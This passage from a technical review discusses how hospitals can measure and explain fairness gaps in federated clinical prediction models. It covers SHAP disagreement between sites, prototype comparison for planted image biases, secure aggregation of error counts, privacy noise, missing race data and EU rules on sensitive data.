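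Retuning has had similar problems. In the study of GLoRIA and MedCLIP, it increased unfairness in every model except GLoRIA. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* transferred a model that predicts long-term opioid use to the US veterans' health system. Retraining raised the AUC, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, among others. The paper suggests trying separate cutoffs for different patient groups.

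Before any adjustment, a hospital has to establish that there is a gap, and small groups make this difficult. Suppose the model flags 16 of 20 ill patients in group Y and 160 of 200 in group X. Both rates are 80%, so the observed gap is zero. A standard 95% confidence interval for small samples, the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of ill patients and z is 1.96. This gives 58% to 92% for group Y and 74% to 85% for group X. Combining the two intervals, the true gap could be anything from 13 points in group Y's favour to 22 points against it. The hospital could not honestly report that the model is fair, and it would have no basis for changing group Y's cutoff either.

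Schrouff and colleagues suggest running a model in the background before it affects care, which would let a hospital collect outcomes without risk to patients. Some groups may still be too small to set a cutoff for. Two of the 12 hospitals that Tan and colleagues studied had data on 42 and 41 Black patients, out of more than 2,500 patients each. If a tenth of those Black patients had the outcome, each hospital would have about four cases.

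## Explaining and auditing a model when no one can see all the data

A hospital with four cases from a group cannot measure how well a model works for that group, but a network of hospitals may have several hundred such cases. In a federation, nobody can look at all those records together. This complicates explanations, because SHAP compares a patient with a population and each hospital's population is different. It complicates fairness audits less, because error rates depend only on counts, which hospitals can add up without exchanging records.

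### One patient, two explanations

Suppose a shared model predicts the risk of readmission to hospital as

risk (%) = 0.5 × deprivation index + 2 × blood marker

In an example with invented figures, a patient with a deprivation index of 50 and a marker of 5 has a predicted risk of 35%. The index describes the patient's postcode and runs from 0 to 100. Two hospitals of equal size explain this prediction with the independent version of SHAP, each using its own patients as the comparison.

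| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deprivation index | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Average blood marker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average predicted risk | 19% | 39% | 29% |
| **Attribution to deprivation (points)** | **+10** | **−10** | **0** |
| **Attribution to blood marker (points)** | **+6** | **+6** | **+6** |
| Predicted risk for this patient | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Both hospitals' figures are correct, because the patient's area is poorer than usual for hospital 1 and better off than usual for hospital 2. The zero in the last column is also correct, since SHAP would give the same figure if it compared her with the patients of both hospitals together. But an auditor who saw only that zero might conclude that the model ignores deprivation, even though a ten-point difference on the index changes anyone's predicted risk by five percentage points.

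With the independent version, the average of the hospitals' attributions, weighted by their numbers of patients, always equals the attribution against the pooled population, as it does in this example. Averaging therefore reproduces the explanation a central database would give, but it discards the disagreement between hospitals. To show this disagreement, the hospitals could publish their separate values beside the average, or average the absolute values, which gives 10 here.

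Bogdanova, Imakura and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration*, produced the same contradiction with census data. They split the records between two simulated data holders so that 90% of people in one set had high incomes and only 3% in the other. When both holders explained the same prediction for one person, marital status had a positive attribution for the first holder and an equally large negative one for the second, so a plain average would have been about zero. A fairness auditor would not want to lose this attribution, because marital status was one of the inputs that took over from sex in the census experiment by Begley and colleagues. Bogdanova and colleagues hand-picked the case and designed the split as a worst case, and their holders shared transformed data instead of model parameters.

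One remedy is to give both data holders the same artificial records for comparison. Across several datasets, including one on heart disease and one on diabetes, this reduced the average disagreement by a factor of at least 1.75. Hospitals still have to decide which population the shared records should represent. A doctor who wants to know why a patient stands out on her ward may find a local comparison more useful, while an auditor comparing hospitals needs a common one.

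### Methods for federated explanations

Later methods differ mainly in what the sites share. In *Federated SHAP* (2026), Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues have the sites jointly compute 50 typical records to use as a shared comparison population. For images, the sites train a generator that produces artificial ones. When ten simulated sites had no common population, explanations from different sites gave the same input opposite signs for the same record. Explanations based on the typical records were up to three times closer to those from pooled data than explanations based on random records. However, none of the data was clinical, and 50 typical records could easily leave out a group that makes up 1% of patients.

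Averaging the sites' SHAP values avoids that problem but requires every site to run the model on the patient, which means sending her record to all of them. XorSHAP, proposed by Jetchev and Vuille, might help because it computes SHAP values while keeping the input data private. In *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues replace the plain average with one that gives more weight to sites with better models and better explanations. With 12 to 16 sites, the weighted explanations were more faithful to the model. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that explanations can be less accurate for some groups of patients. If one hospital treats most of such a group, this weighting could reduce that hospital's influence because its explanations are less accurate.

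Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, try to make the sites agree during training. Each site fits a small model that imitates the main one and sends the server its most important inputs for each class. The server takes the median or a trimmed average, and a penalty pulls each site's explanation towards the result. If an input has an attribution of 0.4 at one hospital and zero at four others, the median is zero, and the penalty pulls the first hospital's attribution towards it. The penalty does not alter the main model, which Wasif and colleagues count as an advantage because accuracy is unaffected. But this also gives auditors a reason for caution, because the explanations could converge while the predictions stayed as unfair as before. The insulin study by He and colleagues had the same weakness.

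Little is known about whether federation itself makes explanations worse. In *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues reviewed 37 studies published up to April 2023 and found only one that had measured the effect, using a model that predicted the length of taxi rides. Input rankings differed between sites, but the combined attributions agreed with those of a model trained on pooled data. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), an experiment on detecting faked videos, scored heat maps by how much the model's output changed when the researchers altered the highlighted pixels. Federated models averaged 0.166 and 0.108, compared with 0.069 for the pooled model. The standard deviations were at least 0.30, so the result is better evidence that federation does not seriously harm explanations than that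 it improves them.

These methods aim for explanations that agree between sites, are faithful to the model or resemble a pooled explanation. A model that misses twice as many ill patients in one group as in another could still do well on all three. *Explainable AI Approaches in Federated Learning* (Tunduny and Shibwabo, 2026), a review in JMIR AI, covers 26 studies, seven of them on health. None of the performance measures it lists, such as accuracy, precision and recall, compares groups of people. Most of these studies explain a federated model without testing whether it is fair. Chang and Shokri's work on census data is a better example to follow because they first measured the gap between men and women, then used attributions to trace it.

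### Comparing example parts between hospitals

*MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning* (Naumova, Devos and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to find bias in a federation. It uses an image model whose diagnoses can be explained by comparison. The model divides an X-ray into patches and describes each patch with a list of 128 numbers. It also learns ten example parts, called prototypes, for each diagnosis, in the same numerical form. The model finds the patch most similar to each prototype, scores the match, and combines the weighted scores into a diagnosis. A radiologist can see what a prototype represents by looking at the patches that match it best.

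The federated version works as follows:

1. Each hospital trains a model on its own X-rays and learns local prototypes.
2. The hospitals also train a shared model, in which the server averages their prototypes and other parameters.
3. Each hospital finds the patches in its own X-rays that best match the local and the shared prototypes.
4. If the two sets of patches differ greatly, the hospital suspects a bias in its own data or someone else's.

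No X-ray leaves a hospital, because each one views the shared prototypes on its own images.

Naumova and colleagues tested this on Stanford's CheXpert collection, which they divided at random among four simulated sites. They trained separate models to detect enlarged hearts (48,600 training images) and fluid around the lungs (37,088). The table shows balanced accuracy when no site had a planted bias. In the "personalised" version, the sites shared only the prototypes and the last layer.

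| Condition | Local | Pooled | Shared | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.6% | 74.5% | 74.1% | 63.7% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 70.7% | 76.0% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The researchers then planted a bias at one site. They added a small red emoji to that site's positive images for enlarged hearts and replaced its positive images for fluid with X-rays that showed chest drains. Doctors insert drains to remove such fluid, so this shortcut could arise in a real hospital.

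| Model | Heart: biased site's images | Heart: other sites' images | Fluid: biased site's images | Fluid: other sites' images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased site's own model | 100% | 50% | 73.2% | 50.4% |
| Shared | 61.5% | 55.9% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Personalised | 89.8% | 50.0% | 64.8% | 49.9% |

One biased site out of four reduced the shared fluid model's performance to chance. The shared heart model did slightly better, at 56% to 62%.

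Which hospital would notice a problem depended on the bias. In the emoji case, the biased site's own heart prototypes matched the emoji while the shared ones still matched the heart, so comparing the two would have alerted that site to a fault in its data. The other three sites would have seen little difference. In the drain case, the shared prototypes moved to the upper chest, where drains often appear, instead of the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects. The unbiased sites had the clearer warning because their own prototypes still matched the bottom of the lungs.

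The heart results also show that a bad model can give a sensible-looking explanation. The shared prototypes pointed to the heart, but accuracy at the unbiased sites was about 16 points below what a local model achieved without the bias. Those hospitals would have learned more from testing the model on their own patients. The prototypes are most useful for finding the cause after a model fails such a test. Naumova and colleagues demonstrated the comparison with example images but did not test how often radiologists would spot the difference.

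The method is suited to visible biases that affect many images of one diagnosis at one or a few sites. A demographic gap may have none of these properties. If every hospital has too few patients from a group, or uses the same biased label, local and shared prototypes will agree, and comparing them won't expose the problem. The method is also poorly suited to racial bias in X-rays, because radiologists normally cannot see race in the images. Even a correct prototype can hide a gap, because a model could use the bottom of the lungs in everyone and still miss more cases in women.

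*Identifying and Mitigating Systematic Bias in Federated Learning for Biomedical Images*, a summary of the study, mentions demographic imbalance as a possible cause of bias, but the researchers planted only visible objects in their experiments and did not compare patient groups. The random split also made the task easier. Real hospitals differ in scanners and patients, so their prototypes might differ even when nothing is wrong. Naumova and colleagues cite skin colour as a difference that a skin model may need to account for.

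### Adding up counts

A network can measure a fairness gap directly if each hospital counts four kinds of patient in every group: ill and flagged (TP), ill and missed (FN), healthy and flagged (FP), and healthy and cleared (TN). For group X over all hospitals k,

true positive rate = Σₖ TPₖ(X) / Σₖ [TPₖ(X) + FNₖ(X)]

false positive rate = Σₖ FPₖ(X) / Σₖ [FPₖ(X) + TNₖ(X)]

Two groups therefore require eight numbers from each hospital. The hospitals have to add their counts together before dividing, as these invented figures for one group show.

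| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 45 | 12 | 1 | 58 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 50% | 81% |

Averaging the three hospitals' rates would give 67%, because hospital 3's two patients would count as much as hospital 1's fifty. To check calibration, hospitals also need to count all patients and ill patients in each band of risk scores. AUC is harder to compute because it compares the scores of ill and healthy patients who may have attended different hospitals, but counts by score band give a good approximation.

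Hospitals may not want a coordinator to see even these counts. Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the total and nothing else. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose the numbers are 700 for hospitals 1 and 2, 300 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 150 for hospitals 2 and 3. The hospitals could then send

- hospital 1: 45 + 700 − 300 = 445
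- hospital 2: 12 − 700 + 150 = −538
- hospital 3: 1 + 300 − 150 = 151

The secret numbers cancel, and the total is 58. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so a masked count reveals nothing about the true count.

A network total gives only the global gap. FedFACT, Zhang and colleagues' method, defines a separate table of outcomes for every group at every site, which is enough to calculate both the global gap and each site's local gap. With secure aggregation, the coordinator never sees those separate tables. Each hospital can still calculate its own local gap and submit a 1 if it exceeds, say, ten points and a 0 if not. The total then shows how many hospitals exceed the threshold without identifying them.

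### Very small groups

Totals can still expose individuals. If hospital 3 left the network and the others repeated the calculation, anyone who compared the two results would learn that the model had flagged one of that hospital's two ill patients and missed the other. A network can withhold totals below a minimum size, but then no one can audit the model's performance for the smallest groups.

The alternative is to add random noise. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) has each hospital add noise to its counts before encrypting them. If one patient can change a count by at most 1, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 at the paper's privacy setting (ε = 0.5). For a group with 200 ill patients and a true positive rate near 80%, adding this noise once to each total would typically shift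 the measured rate by about 1.2 percentage points. If 30 hospitals each added their own noise, the typical shift would be about 6.4 points. With only 20 ill patients, even noise added once would typically shift the rate by about 12 points.

Ali and colleagues also give a formula for the least privacy a network must give up to check demographic parity:

ε ≥ 2 / (τ × size of the smaller group)

Here τ is the accepted error, and a larger ε means weaker privacy. If τ is five points, ε must be at least 0.04 for a group of 1,000 and at least 2 for a group of 20. People in the smallest groups therefore have to give up the most privacy for an equally precise check.

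Combining hospitals does not always produce enough cases. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of how federations cope with faulty or hostile sites, includes a test on breast cancer records. The test data contained 32 deaths, including two in Europe and one in Canada. Performance fell sharply for patients in the American South in some conditions, but the paper reports this "as a remark, not a finding" because only four deaths occurred there.

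### Missing and inconsistent race records

Hospitals can add their counts only if they define the groups in the same way. One may record "Asian" where another distinguishes Chinese from Indian patients. Since the broad category cannot be split afterwards, the network ends up using the coarsest grouping. Crowson and colleagues found that only one of the 13 real federations in their review reported using a common framework to make the sites' data compatible.

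Missing race data can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 ill patients recorded as group Y and 320 of 400 recorded as group X, or 80% of each. Another 50 ill patients have no recorded race, and the model flagged 20 of them. If those 20 all belong to X and the 30 it missed all belong to Y, the true rates are 81% for X and 62% for Y. If the reverse is true, they are 74% for X and 83% for Y. The gap could therefore be anything from 19 points against Y to 9 points in its favour, even before allowing for chance.

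Hospitals should at least report patients without a recorded race as a separate group. The true positive rate for those patients is only 40% in this example, so reporting it would show the network that something was wrong. Researchers in this field often neglect missing data of any kind. Tunduny and Shibwabo report in one place that 19 of their 26 studies did not clearly deal with it, and in another that 20 did not.

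### Permission to use sensitive data

A hospital needs data on race or ethnicity to compare groups, but European law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act to make these checks easier. It added *Article 4a*, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers some deployers, meaning organisations that use a system, as a hospital does.

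The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. They gave developers wider permission to look for bias but delayed the duty to do so by postponing the deadlines for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for the permission to remain narrow.

A developer would probably struggle to show that collecting patients' records is strictly necessary if adding up eight counts from each hospital is enough to measure a gap. Each hospital would still need a legal basis for using its own patients' race data in the counts. The deletion rule may also be awkward in practice, because a gap can reopen when the patients or equipment change, and a hospital that has deleted its audit data would have to assemble it again.

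### Reports that others can verify

A hospital or developer might prefer to report a smaller fairness gap than its model has. Ali and colleagues propose cryptographic checks against this. Each hospital publishes a commitment, a sealed number that it cannot change later, and proves without revealing the number that it lies between zero and the hospital's total number of patients. The hospitals then add the encrypted counts, and several of them must cooperate to decrypt the total. In the paper's tests, the system reduced a demographic parity gap from 0.231 to 0.031 and took 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary federated averaging. The health records came from MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one Boston hospital, so the tests do not show how the system would work between real institutions.

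The cryptography ensures that the network adds up the submitted counts correctly, but it doesn't verify that the counts are true. A hospital with 500 patients could not claim to have flagged 600. But if it had flagged 30 of 50 ill patients in group Y, it could report 45 and still pass the check, because 45 is within the allowed range.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests how well different statistical methods for pooling results from several auditors of the same model withstand false reports. Its experiments use language models that classify online comments and biographies. False reports would be harder to identify in a hospital network, because an unusual gap at one hospital may be real. A method that discounts outliers could therefore discard the result the audit was meant to find. An outside inspector could instead draw a random sample of patients at each hospital and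 compare their records with the reported counts. The inspector would need to see some patient data, but far fewer records than a central database would hold.
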